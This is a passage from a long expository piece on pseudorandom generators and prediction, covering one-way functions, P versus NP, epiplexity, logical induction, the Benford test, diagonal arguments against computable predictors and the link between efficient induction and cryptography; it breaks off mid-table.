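The generator therefore turns the 2k bits of x and r into 2k + 1 bits: f(x), r and the parity. For a longer output, it keeps the first 2k bits as its new state, outputs the last one, and repeats. The toy generator also updates a state and outputs one bit at each step. Another hybrid argument, over the steps, shows that the long output is secure if the single step is.

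Most candidate functions are not rearrangements, so many inputs may share an output and f(x) can be far from uniformly random. Håstad and colleagues showed how to extract nearly uniform bits from any one-way function. Levin described a specific function that is one-way if any function is. Together these results give an explicit generator that is secure if any generator is, though it is much too slow to use.

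Designers of practical generators usually start from a fast cipher that has withstood years of attacks. They assume that this particular cipher is secure, which is a stronger assumption than the existence of some one-way function.

### P, NP and what remains unproved

If one-way functions exist, then P differs from NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A proposed seed is easy to check by running the generator and comparing the outputs.

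If P equalled NP, an agent could also efficiently answer the question "Does any seed that starts with these bits produce this output?" It could then find the seed one bit at a time. Suppose the toy generator has produced 00011. The agent would ask about seeds starting with 0 and get a yes. It would get a no for 00, so the second bit must be 1. It would also get a no for 010 and then for 0110, which leaves only the seed 0111, or 7. For a 128-bit seed, the agent would need 128 questions instead of 2^128 trials, so every generator with a 128-bit seed would become predictable soon after its first 128 bits.

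The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) points out in *Every call* that a proof that P ≠ NP would not establish that secure generators exist. P ≠ NP means only that, for some problems in NP, every efficient algorithm fails on some inputs, whereas security requires every efficient algorithm to fail on almost all random seeds. In 1995, Impagliazzo described five possible worlds that differ in which problems are hard. In two of them, P ≠ NP but there are no one-way functions, so every generator could be predicted efficiently. A later section explains how this relates to learning in general.

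When Aaronson wrote this, on 27 November 2026, P ≠ NP was still unproved. Four days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP. It shows that no polynomial-size circuit that can only add and multiply can compute the permanent, a particular sum of products of the entries in a matrix. Ordinary programs can also work with the individual bits of a number. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that it is still unknown whether such programs can compute functions of this difficulty in polynomial time.

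The year's results moved expert opinion only slightly. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson puts his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis had lowered it from 97% to 95%, and the proof of VP ≠ VNP then raised it by a point.

Secure generators, if they exist, also make P ≠ NP harder to prove. In the 1990s, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that many proofs about the limits of small circuits implicitly contain an efficient test that separates the functions such circuits can compute from random functions. Such a test would break any sufficiently strong generator, so if such generators exist, proofs of this type cannot establish P ≠ NP. Aaronson expects that the proofs of VP ≠ VNP avoid this obstacle because they end with a diagonalization, which constructs something that differs from every item on a list.

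### How hardness assumptions can change

Some candidate one-way functions come from lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices whose running time grows only a little faster than a polynomial. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), judged that the security of these systems grows much more slowly with lattice size than researchers had believed. But breaking even the smallest versions of the current US standards this way would take far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations, which is more than earlier attacks need. NIST (2026), the agency that issues those standards, said on 3 December that it remained confident in them. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and none on unstructured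 lattices.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the systems that protect the internet. They have not published the methods, but they describe the flaws as mathematical and say these "have always existed". If the flaws allow efficient attacks, those systems never met the definition of security, even when every known attack failed. Secure generators could still exist, because they require only one function that is one-way.

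## What a bounded agent should predict instead

A bounded agent that cannot find the seed still has to give a probability for every bit. If the generator is secure, the agent's best forecast is one half each time. If it favours one value, whatever efficient rule it uses to choose, it picks the wrong one about half the time and its log loss goes up. Giving the favoured value 60% raises the average loss from 1 bit per forecast to 1.029, which adds about 29,000 bits over a million forecasts. Giving it 90% raises the average to 1.74 bits.

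### Knowledge and ignorance

Someone who knows nothing about a sequence may also start with one half. For example, an agent that believes it is watching a coin of unknown bias, and considers every bias equally likely, gives the first bit a probability of one half. If the first ten bits are all ones, it raises its forecast for another 1 to 11/12. An agent that knows it faces a secure generator stays at one half, because about one seed in a thousand begins with ten ones and an efficient agent can infer nothing useful from that beginning.

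The two agents also disagree about how many ones will appear in a million bits. Under the coin theory, every total is equally likely, so a total between 498,000 and 502,000 has a probability of only 0.4%. The agent that knows about the generator gives that range a probability of more than 99.99%, and its forecast is correct for nearly every seed. The theory that each bit is independently a one with probability one half is therefore detailed and implies many confident predictions.

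These predictions cover everything an efficient agent can measure. Finzi and colleagues give the example of quicksort, a common sorting method that makes random choices as it runs. If quicksort took noticeably longer with a generator's bits than with coin tosses, its running time could be used to tell the two apart, and the generator would not be secure. An agent that treats a secure generator's bits as coin tosses can therefore trust its estimate of how long the sorting will take.

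### Fortnow's theorem

Fortnow (2026) proved in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* that any efficient model that predicts a secure generator's output at least as well as giving each bit a probability of one half must be almost identical to that prediction. The model may have a polynomial amount of built-in information, such as the weights of a neural network, as long as nobody chooses this information to suit the particular seed. The theorem makes no assumption about how the model got its weights, so it applies whatever the training method.

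The proof compares the model with the uniform distribution, which gives each string of n bits probability 2^−n. The model gives a string x probability μ(x). Its excess loss on x is log₂(1/μ(x)) − n, the number of bits by which its log loss exceeds that of the uniform distribution.

1. On truly random strings, the average excess loss is never negative. A model can make some strings more probable only by making others less so, and on average this costs more than it gains. The average is zero only if the model is exactly uniform.
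2. On the generator's outputs, the average excess loss is zero or less, because the model does at least as well there as the uniform distribution.
3. An efficient algorithm can compute the excess loss of any string. If the two averages differed noticeably, a test could exploit this by accepting each string with a probability proportional to the model's log loss on it. A secure generator allows no such test, so the difference between the averages is negligible.
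4. The average on random strings is therefore at least zero and at most negligible, which means that the model is almost exactly uniform.

The toy generator, which isn't secure, shows how a model that predicts better than the uniform distribution can be used to test for generated strings. Its seeds produce 16 of the 32 possible five-bit strings. Suppose a model divides 90% of its probability equally among those 16 strings and spreads the other 10% equally over all 32. Its log loss is 4.07 bits on every output of the generator, compared with 5 for the uniform distribution, but it averages 6.20 bits on random strings. This gap of more than 2 bits makes generated strings easy to recognise.

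Step 3 requires a limit on the model's log loss, so the model must not give any string too small a probability. Neural networks normally meet this condition because softmax, the function that turns their outputs into probabilities, never gives exactly zero. Fortnow also proves a version without the condition, by mixing a tiny share of the uniform distribution into the model. In that version, the model may give a few strings zero probability, but its probabilities still differ from uniform ones by a negligible amount in total.

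The uniform distribution is nevertheless a very inaccurate description of the generator's output. With a 256-bit seed and a million bits of output, its log loss is 999,744 bits higher than that of a Bayesian who can weigh all the seeds. The generator quickly draws samples from the true distribution, but a forecaster needs the probabilities of strings, and to find these it has to know which seeds produce each string. Fortnow shows that forecasting each next bit efficiently is equivalent to computing such probabilities efficiently.

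Pierre-Simon Laplace held that people use probability to make up for the limits of their minds. On the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Fortnow applies this idea to machine learning and suggests that models handle complicated data partly because they can spread probability over several answers instead of choosing one.

### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

The measures that Finzi and colleagues introduced in January 2026 divide the information in data into two parts, what an observer with limited time can learn and what remains unpredictable. A model in their sense is a program that can do two things within a time limit T: compute the probability of any string of n bits, and draw samples with those probabilities. The best model P minimises the sum

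length of P + average log loss of P on the data.

The log loss of this best model is the time-bounded entropy of the data. The length of the model's program, in bits, is called epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", and it measures the structure the observer can use. For n coin tosses, the time-bounded entropy is about n bits and the epiplexity is a small constant, since a very short program describes the uniform distribution. Both are small for a source that produces either 010101… or 101010… with equal probability.

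Suppose a secure generator stretches k bits into n, and efficient tests have an advantage of at most ε. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer limited to polynomial time,

n − 2 − nε < time-bounded entropy ≤ n + c, and

epiplexity ≤ c + nε,

where c is a constant, essentially the length of a program for the uniform distribution.

The proof bounds how often an efficient model can save at least t bits on an n-bit string by giving it probability at least 2^−(n−t). Because the probabilities sum to one, at most 2^(n−t) strings can have a probability that high, and a random string is among them with probability at most 2^−t. An efficient test can check whether a string is among them, so the probability for the generator's output can be higher by at most ε, which makes it at most 2^−t + ε. Adding this up for t from 1 to n gives an average saving of at most 1 + nε bits.

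The bound on epiplexity follows by subtraction. The uniform model's program length and log loss add up to n + c bits, and the best model's total is no larger. The best model's log loss is nearly n bits, so its program can be at most slightly longer than c bits.

The measures give very different results for a 256-bit seed, a million bits of output and an advantage of at most one in a million.

| Measure | Value |
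|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | At most 256 bits |
| Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity | At most 256 bits plus the length of the generator's code |
| Time-bounded entropy, for polynomial time | More than 999,997 bits |
| Epiplexity, for polynomial time | At most c + 1 bits |

Without a time limit, the best model would contain the generator's code and average over all the seeds. Its log loss would be 256 bits, and its program would be about as long as the code. Under the polynomial time limit, the best model omits the code, because including it wouldn't improve the forecasts enough to offset the added length.

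A rough way to estimate epiplexity is to train a neural network and add up, over the whole of training, how far its loss is above its final value. On a secure generator's output, the loss cannot fall noticeably below one bit per bit of output, so training cannot noticeably improve a network that starts with uniform forecasts. Finzi and colleagues contrast this output with data from chaotic systems, such as simplified models of the weather. An observer can't predict the exact state of a chaotic system far ahead, but can still learn which states are common and which are rare. The only such pattern to learn in a secure generator's output is that it looks uniform.

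### A short program that is hard to find

Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a given time. It stays near 256 bits here because a short program containing the generator's code and the seed prints the string quickly. The time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits, although it also limits running time. The complexity is so much lower because its limit covers only the time needed to run the program, not the time needed to find it.

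Time-bounded entropy better reflects a predictor's situation because it averages a single model's loss over all seeds. A program with one seed built in has infinite average loss because it assigns zero probability to the outputs of other seeds.

If secure generators exist, computing the time-bounded complexity of a given string must be hard. Suppose a generator outputs a million bits, and its code and seed together take 2,000 bits. Every output then has a complexity of at most about 2,000, but fewer than one in 2^997,000 million-bit strings have a complexity that low. An efficient algorithm for computing this complexity would therefore distinguish the generator's outputs from random strings almost perfectly.

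In some cases a good efficient model exists, but no efficient learner can find it. Fortnow describes data made of messages encrypted with the same secret key, each followed by its original text. A model with the key among its weights could predict the original text perfectly, but a training method that found these weights from examples would break the cipher. A generator with a fresh random seed doesn't present this difficulty, because its best efficient model is the uniform one, which needs no training.

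### Facts that more computation would settle

An agent facing a generator is uncertain in two ways. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates both with a computer whose program is known. Someone may be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss they didn't see. Or they may know everything relevant but not have had time to work out the answer, for example whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. Thinking for longer can settle the digit but not the coin toss, which has to be observed.

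Once a generator's output is long enough to identify the seed, the only remaining uncertainty is about the result of a calculation. The digits of π involve only this kind of uncertainty, because they have no seed. The usual definition of a secure generator averages over random seeds, so it doesn't apply to them. The digits look random in statistical tests, but Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, note that nobody seems to know whether a predictor can guess the nth digit better than chance in fewer than about n steps. For the 10^100th digit, that many steps would take more than 10^74 years at 10^18 steps per second.

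Researchers have studied what a bounded agent should believe about such digits by replacing averages over seeds with frequencies in long sequences of similar questions. The resulting theories all describe what an agent learns in the long run.

### The Benford test

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) proposes a simple test for any method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. It uses a sequence of powers of 3 that grows extremely fast. The first is 3³ = 27, the second is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987, and the third is a tower of exponents containing more than seven trillion threes. The first digit of that third number will probably never be known. The problem is to decide what probability a reasoner should give to the claim that this digit is a 1.

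Benford's law states that in many collections of numbers, the first digit is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30.1% of the numbers begin with a 1. The law provably holds for the ordinary powers of 3, and six of the first twenty begin with a 1. The huge numbers in the sequence are also powers of 3, but nobody knows a quick way to predict their first digits. A method passes the Benford test if it runs within a fixed time limit and the probability it assigns to a first digit of 1 approaches 30.1% as the sequence goes on.

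A programmer could pass this test by writing 30.1% into the code. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore generalise it to every sequence of statements that behaves like tosses of a biased coin, which they call an irreducible pattern. Such a pattern has a probability p, and no fast, short rule can pick out statements from it that are true noticeably more or less often than p. If a rule W is k(W) bits long, the frequency r of true statements among the first m it picks must satisfy

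|r − p| < c · k(W) · √(log log m) / √m

for some constant c. The allowed deviation shrinks with m at about the rate at which frequencies settle down in real coin tosses. If a coin with probability p actually decided which statements were true, they would form an irreducible pattern with probability 1.

The 2015 paper gives an algorithm that passes the generalised test. To assign a probability to a new statement, the algorithm compares candidate probabilities with the share of true statements in various classes that contain it, counting only statements it has had time to prove or disprove. It gives more weight to classes with short descriptions and chooses the probability that best fits their frequencies. For the Nth statement, it takes roughly N⁴ times as long to run as the rules it is tested against.

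The theorem guarantees the right probability only in the limit, with no bound on how long the algorithm takes to get close to it. To conclude that the algorithm gives 30.1% for the huge powers of 3, one must also assume that their first digits form an irreducible pattern, which nobody has proved.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* extends this approach to all the statements of a formal language and to the relationships between them. It treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of one half. Each day, a slow theorem prover adds proofs, traders buy and sell, and the market sets new prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a market that no trader with a polynomial-time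 strategy can exploit.

Garrabrant and colleagues construct such a market. Their algorithm combines a growing list of traders into one large trader, and each day it looks for prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing.

"Logical Induction" proves a theorem about statements whose truth looks random. A sequence of statements is pseudorandom with frequency p if the share of true ones approaches p in every infinite selection that an efficient rule can make, even a rule that uses the market's prices. For such a sequence, the market's price for the nth statement on day n approaches p.

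The proof shows that a persistently wrong price would create a profitable strategy. If p is one half but the price keeps returning to 40 cents, a trader could buy each time it does, holding at most one unsettled share at a time to limit its risk. Since its purchases follow an efficient rule, half of them would pay out in the long run. The trader would gain an average of 10 cents a share, and its profits would grow without limit, which a logical inductor rules out.

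One example uses digits of π at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that computing the nth of these digits takes until long after day n. If no efficient rule predicts the digits, the day-n price of a contract that pays $1 if the nth one is a 7 approaches 10 cents as n grows. Once there has been enough time to compute the digit, the contract's price moves towards $1 if it is a 7 and towards zero otherwise.

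If the generator has one fixed seed, the market eventually learns to predict every bit, because some efficient trader has that seed built in and can compute each bit in time. For a secure generator with a 256-bit seed, this takes an infeasible amount of computation. One half remains the best forecast only while the agent's computation is small compared with that needed to search for the seed.

Forecasts of one half can also look badly calibrated when many statements share one answer. Garrabrant and colleagues describe blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more statements, where a single remote digit of π decides every statement in a block. Before that digit is known, one half is the right probability for each statement. But after a block of a billion true statements, nearly all the statements recently forecast at one half have been true. A stronger version of the theorem covers this case by measuring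 calibration only on statements far enough apart for earlier answers to arrive in between. A secure generator's bits don't cause this problem, because an efficient observer would notice long blocks of identical bits.

These guarantees also have no deadline. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function can give, for every provable statement, a day by which its price will be close to $1. Such a function could be used to decide which statements are provable, which no algorithm can do. They stress that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use" and compare them to Solomonoff's predictor, which is also a theoretical ideal.

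### Bounded inductive rationality

An agent often has to make a decision as well as assign a probability. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a choice between a guaranteed payment of 0.6 and a payment equal to the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Under standard decision theory, the agent should compute the digit and choose accordingly. An agent that can't compute the digit or guess it better than chance should take the 0.6.

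Over a million choices of this kind, an agent that always takes the certain payment earns 600,000, and one that always bets on the digit earns about 500,000. An agent that could compute the digits would bet only when the digit was a 1 and would earn about 800,000, so the extra computation is worth about 200,000.

In the theory, an agent faces a long series of decisions. For each one, it chooses an option and estimates the reward. The agent has access to a set of efficient hypotheses, each of which provides a recommended option and a promised reward. The agent must meet two conditions.

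- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested its recommendations, and the total shortfall between promises and rewards in these tests must grow without limit.

Suppose one hypothesis always recommends betting on the digit and promises a reward of 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, its tests earn an average of 0.5, which is more than it promises, so the agent has no grounds for rejecting it. The agent's estimate must therefore rise to at least 0.49, and the same holds for promises ever closer to 0.5. Another hypothesis recommends the certain payment and always earns exactly the reward it promises. To earn as much as it estimates, the agent has to take the certain payment when the payment is above 0.5 and bet on the digit when the payment is below 0.5, with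 increasingly rare exceptions.

In general, if an option's payoffs look random to efficient rules and average μ, the agent's average reward in the limit is at least μ. An algorithm can meet both conditions by holding an auction among hypotheses in each round. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays the reward it promised and collects the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. The auction takes only slightly more time than the hypotheses need, but Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, no algorithm can meet both conditions within the hypotheses' own time limit.

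Here again, the agent only has to learn to assign equal probability to each possible digit. It may start with different probabilities, and the theory doesn't determine what probability it should give to a single unsolved problem such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

### Can a settled fact have a probability?

A bounded agent can reasonably give a probability of one half to the next bit of a generator, or to a distant binary digit of π, even though each is already fixed as 0 or 1. People do the same for a coin that has already landed under someone's hand. In both cases, the probability describes what the observer can work out and doesn't require a further chance event. Quanta Magazine's *Computation Is All Around Us* (2024) describes randomness itself as "just computation we cannot predict".

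The objection is stronger as a point about logic. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from the rules of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies it. A perfectly coherent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. A bounded agent violates this rule whenever it assigns probability one half to a bit that follows from the generator's code and the output it has already seen.

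The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them can fall victim to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. If the next bit is a 0, paying 50 cents for a share in "the next bit is a 1" is such a bet, because a 1 is logically impossible. But to profit from this reliably, a bookmaker has to know which bits are 0, and a bookmaker without the seed would have to do the same calculation as the agent to find out. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require only that a reasoner's beliefs be safe from every betting strategy that an efficient algorithm can carry out.

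This reply doesn't protect the agent from someone who chose the seed. That person can choose to offer only bets the agent will lose, so the agent should treat the offer as evidence about the bit. A probability of one half is the right forecast for an agent that has seen the output and the code but has no such evidence.

The bounded agent gives up full coherence. Its beliefs may contradict consequences it has not yet worked out, and even a logical inductor becomes fully coherent only in the limit. Earlier writers suggested relaxing the laws of probability until a reasoner proves the relevant implication, but this does not settle which probability to use in the meantime. For a question in a long, unpredictable series, the theorems on pseudorandom sequences give the probability as the frequency of true cases in that series. An isolated conjecture may have no obvious series to use.

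### The cost of the forecast

Once the agent knows that it faces a secure generator, it needs almost no computation to make its forecast. Finzi and colleagues use the fact that a program of constant length can compute the uniform distribution in time proportional to the number of bits. A Bayesian who weighs every 256-bit seed has to run the generator about 10^77 times.

Knowing that one half is the best forecast can be harder than producing it. That knowledge depends on the generator being secure, which is unproved, and an agent that has to discover the right frequency for itself may need a great deal of data and computation. Neither difficulty increases the computation needed for each forecast. The bounded agent's task is easier only in that it takes less computation, and the agent still loses one bit for every bit it predicts.

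## Whether any computable predictor can match the universal one

The universal predictor M makes at most K errors on the output of a K-bit program, but no computer can run it. No computable predictor has a similar guarantee, because anyone with its code can write a program whose output it always gets wrong.

### The diagonal argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published this argument in 1963 as a criticism of Rudolf Carnap, who was looking for a formal method of inductive reasoning. In Sterkenburg's reconstruction, Putnam required such a method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, but no method can meet both requirements.

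Let p be any computable predictor that guesses the next bit after every possible string. The following program, D, defeats it.

1. Run p on the empty string and output the opposite of its guess.
2. Run p on all the bits output so far and output the opposite of its guess.
3. Repeat step 2 forever.

D's output is computable, since D is a program, and p gets every bit wrong. For example, suppose p guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and 0 if there is a tie. It first guesses 0, so D outputs 1. It then guesses 1, so D outputs 0, which restores the tie. The result is the very simple sequence 101010….

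Forecasting with probabilities doesn't help p, because at every step D can output a bit to which p assigns a probability of at most one half. The log loss of p is then at least 1 bit per step, which is no better than that of a predictor that always assigns probability one half.

M predicts the same sequence well because D, which consists of p's code and a few extra instructions, is only slightly longer than p. If p takes 10,000 bits, M makes at most about 10,000 errors on D's output, while p makes infinitely many.

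D is also nearly as fast as p. If p takes n³ steps to predict the nth bit, D takes about n⁴/4 steps to output its first n bits. A sequence that defeats an efficient predictor can therefore be efficient to compute.

D defeats only p, the predictor it was built for. A second predictor that runs p and reverses its guesses is always right. A secure generator would defeat every efficient predictor, but each would still guess about half the bits correctly, whereas p gets every bit of D wrong. No one has proved that secure generators exist, while the diagonal argument needs no assumptions.

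### Powerful predictors are complicated

A less ambitious aim is to predict every sequence up to some level of complexity. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2018, first issued in 2006), Legg counts a sequence as learned if the predictor makes only finitely many errors on it. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of about n or more.

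In the proof, the predictor never learns the output of its own program D, so that output must have a complexity above n. But D is only a constant longer than the predictor, so the predictor's complexity can't be much below n.

Predictors of about this complexity exist. One has h built in, the number of programs of up to n bits that keep producing output forever. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed enough bits to compare with the data. Without h, it could not determine when to stop waiting for programs that have got stuck. Writing h down takes about n bits, and no algorithm can calculate h for every n.

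M, by contrast, can be defined in one line. Legg concludes that no theory of prediction can be short, very general and computable all at once.

Powerful predictors are also hard to recognise. Any consistent formal system that can express the claim "this predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n" has a limit on n above which it can't prove the claim for any predictor. If it could, a program about log n bits long could search through all proofs and print the first such predictor it found. But any such predictor must have complexity of about n, so a program that short can't print it. Legg estimates that the limit is around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and machine.

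### Sequences that are expensive to compute

These results don't rule out computable predictors that can predict pseudorandom generators. Hibbard points out in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* that the difficulty "lies entirely with sequences that are very expensive to compute".

Legg showed that one short predictor learns every sequence whose first n bits can be computed in fewer than 2^n steps for all large enough n. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. It keeps the programs whose output matches the data and predicts the next bit output by the first of these in a fixed order. Eventually it settles on a program that generates the sequence. The diagonal argument still applies, but this predictor is so slow that computing the first n bits of the sequence built to defeat it takes more than 2^n steps.

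By one estimate, the universe can have performed at most 10^120 elementary operations, and 2^n exceeds this number once n passes 400. Hibbard infers that the predictor can learn any sequence our universe could generate, but would take too long to run in this universe. If a generator's code and seed take 2,000 bits, the predictor first runs the right program after 2,000 bits of output. It then has about 2^2,001 programs to run for 2^2,001 steps each, or more than 10^1,204 steps in total.

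Hibbard extends the result to a game in which an "evader" sees the predictor's guesses and tries to avoid them. Whichever side has enough computing power to simulate all its possible opponents wins every round from some point on. A side can win half the rounds against any opponent by choosing truly at random, but it loses if its choices are pseudorandom and its opponent has a large enough advantage in computing power. In software experiments, the two sides predicted each other with lookup tables that grew after a win and shrank after a loss. Over a wide range of settings, one side ended up with all the memory and kept it.

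### The sequence that defeats M

The diagonal construction also works against M. Each bit of the sequence is the one to which M gives the lower probability, or 0 if the two are equal. M therefore gives the bit that occurs a probability of at most 1/2, so its log loss is at least 1 bit at every step. Since M's errors on any computable sequence eventually stop, this sequence can't be computable.

M behaves on the sequence much as a bounded agent does on a secure generator. After n steps its loss is at least n bits, and at most n plus a constant, because M's loss never exceeds that of a constant forecast of one half by more than a fixed number of bits. This is possible only if M's forecasts approach one half, so M ends up predicting a completely determined sequence as if it were coin tosses.

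No computable predictor does much better than M. M's loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most about the length of the predictor's program, so a 10,000-bit predictor's loss on this sequence can be at most about 10,000 bits lower than M's, however long it runs.

Approximating M does not avoid the problem. A computer can approach the probability M(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer. But a forecast is the ratio of two such probabilities, and as both estimates rise, their ratio can go up or down.

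Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no program can approach M's forecasts themselves from below. If one could, another program could use it to print 1s until the estimated probability of a further 1 rose above one half, then print a 0 and start again. Each run of 1s would end, because M's probability for another 1 rises above one half after a long enough run. The program would therefore print a computable sequence on which M was wrong infinitely often, which is impossible.

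An agent that has to make a forecast must stop approximating at some point. It can only follow a computable rule for when to stop, which makes it a computable predictor, so the diagonal argument applies to it.

An agent with a halting oracle, a device that can determine whether any given program ever stops, could calculate M's forecasts to any accuracy. But a program with the same device could generate the sequence that M fails to predict, and a predictor for all such sequences would need a still more powerful device.

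### Why learning in the limit says little

A generator that runs on a fixed amount of memory must eventually repeat itself. With k bits of memory it has at most 2^k states, and once a state recurs, the output that followed it recurs too. The toy generator repeats after 16 bits. A predictor can therefore record the output in a table, wait for the repetition and read off every later bit, with very little calculation and no theory of how generators work.

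Legg notes that limiting the memory of the machine that generates a sequence makes prediction in the limit trivial for this reason. With 128 bits of memory, the cycle can be 2^128 bits long. The table wouldn't help until the sequence began to repeat, and waiting for that can be as impractical as searching through all 128-bit seeds.

The usual definition of a secure generator excludes this case by limiting the output to a fixed power of the seed's length. A useful comparison of predictors has to measure errors and computing time over an amount of output that an agent could see.

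### What secure generators rule out

If secure generators exist, no efficient predictor can have a guarantee like M's, even on sequences that are efficient to compute. Suppose an efficient predictor made at most ℓ² errors on every sequence that an ℓ-bit program generates in polynomial time. A generator with a 10,000-bit seed and 1,872 bits of code is an 11,872-bit program, so the predictor would make at most about 141 million errors on its output. That output could be 10^12 bits long, the cube of the seed's length, and random guessing would get about 500 billion of those bits wrong, so the predictor would break the generator. The same reasoning rules out a bound of any other fixed power of ℓ, because the generator can produce a longer output.

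If no secure generators exist, almost the reverse is true. Impagliazzo and Levin (1990) wrote in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances* that "universal extrapolation is possible precisely when cryptography is not".

Universal extrapolation uses a time-limited version of M, which is the distribution of outputs when the universal machine runs a random program for t steps. To extrapolate from a string x, an algorithm samples a continuation from this distribution, conditioned on the output beginning with x.

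The method works backwards from the data to a program that could have produced them, then runs that program further to predict the next bits. Getting from a random program to its output is easy, so if one-way functions don't exist, an efficient algorithm can usually reverse the process, choosing nearly at random from all the programs that could have produced the data. If one-way functions do exist, so do secure generators, and no efficient algorithm can extrapolate their output.

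Impagliazzo and Levin only sketched this result and promised the details for a later version. *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) gives the first written proof of the main proposition and works out its consequences for machine learning.

### The difficulty of measuring complexity

Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that one-way functions exist if and only if time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is mildly hard to compute on average. "Mildly" means that every efficient algorithm gets it wrong for at least some small share of the n-bit strings, such as one in n³.

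A string's complexity is easy to estimate roughly, because nearly all strings are incompressible. For 1,000-bit strings, answering "1,000" every time is correct to within about 20 bits for all but roughly one string in a million. Liu and Pass show that an efficient algorithm that did only slightly better than this trivial method would break every one-way function.

The proof that hardness gives a one-way function uses a function that takes a program and a length ℓ, runs the first ℓ bits of the program, and outputs ℓ and the result. Anyone who could invert this function could find the shortest program for a string by trying ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the inversion succeeded.

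The converse starts from the earlier point that an algorithm measuring complexity correctly for every string would recognise a generator's outputs. But one that is right only for most strings might fail on exactly these outputs, since they are very rare. Liu and Pass therefore construct a generator that adds only a few bits to its seed and loses almost none of the seed's randomness. Its outputs are common enough that an algorithm can't fail on most of them and still be right nearly everywhere.

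Efficient induction on average, efficient estimates of complexity on average and the absence of one-way functions are therefore equivalent. In Heuristica, one of Impagliazzo's five worlds, NP has hard problems, but their typical cases are easy. In Pessiland, another of the five, typical cases are hard too, yet there are no one-way functions. Efficient induction works on average in both. Hirahara and Nanashima suggest calling Pessiland "Learnabilica" because weather forecasts would be extremely precise there and recommendation systems highly effective.

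### Sources on which the average-case method fails

"On average" here means that some efficient random process chooses the source of the data, and the algorithm may fail on rare sources. Hirahara and Nanashima measure how hard a source is by its computational depth. The depth of a string x is the number of bits by which its log loss under the time-limited universal distribution exceeds its Kolmogorov complexity. Their algorithm's running time grows exponentially with depth.

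The output of a generator with a random seed is usually shallow, because the seed and the code form a short description that produces it quickly, and a random seed has no shorter description. If there were no one-way functions, the algorithm would predict such an output efficiently.

A seed can also be deep. For example, it might be the first 128 bits of the result of a calculation that takes 2^200 steps. The seed has a very short description, but no fast program can compute the seed from it, so its depth is close to 128 bits. The algorithm might need about 2^128 steps, as many as a search through all the seeds. Such cases are rare because a process that runs for t steps produces a string of depth greater than k with probability at most about t/2^k.

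### Efficient induction for every source

A later theorem by Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference*, covers every efficient source, including deep ones. It assumes that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the complexity of every string, giving a value no lower than K and at most slightly higher than the time-bounded complexity. This assumption would hold if problems in NP were easy on average, but it is false if secure generators exist.

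Under this assumption, one algorithm predicts the output of any randomised program of s bits that generates its data within time t. If the data contain at least on the order of s/(ε²δ) observations, the algorithm's forecast at a randomly chosen observation is within ε of the true probabilities with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in 1/ε and t^(1/δ).

The number of observations comes from the same reasoning as M's error bound. A universal mixture loses at most about s bits more than the true source in total, so its average excess loss over m observations is at most about s/m bits. If m is s/(ε²δ), this bound is ε²δ, so the expected excess loss can exceed ε² on at most a fraction δ of the observations. On the rest, the forecast is within ε of the true probabilities, by a standard inequality.

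The algorithm divides the data into blocks to reduce its running time. The whole sequence may have a depth of about s bits, which would make extrapolation take about 2^s steps. When the algorithm predicts within a block, it gives the universal machine all the earlier blocks as input. This spreads the depth over the blocks, so a typical block has a depth of only about log t bits. The running time is exponential in that depth, and therefore polynomial in t.

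*Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025), a revised version of the paper, removes 1/δ from the exponent but requires many more observations. It also proves a minimum number of observations that even algorithms with unlimited time need. The results below are for a 2,000-bit source with ε and δ both 0.1, and leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | Observations of one bit | Running time |
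|---|---|---|
| Fewest observations | 2 million | About t^10 |
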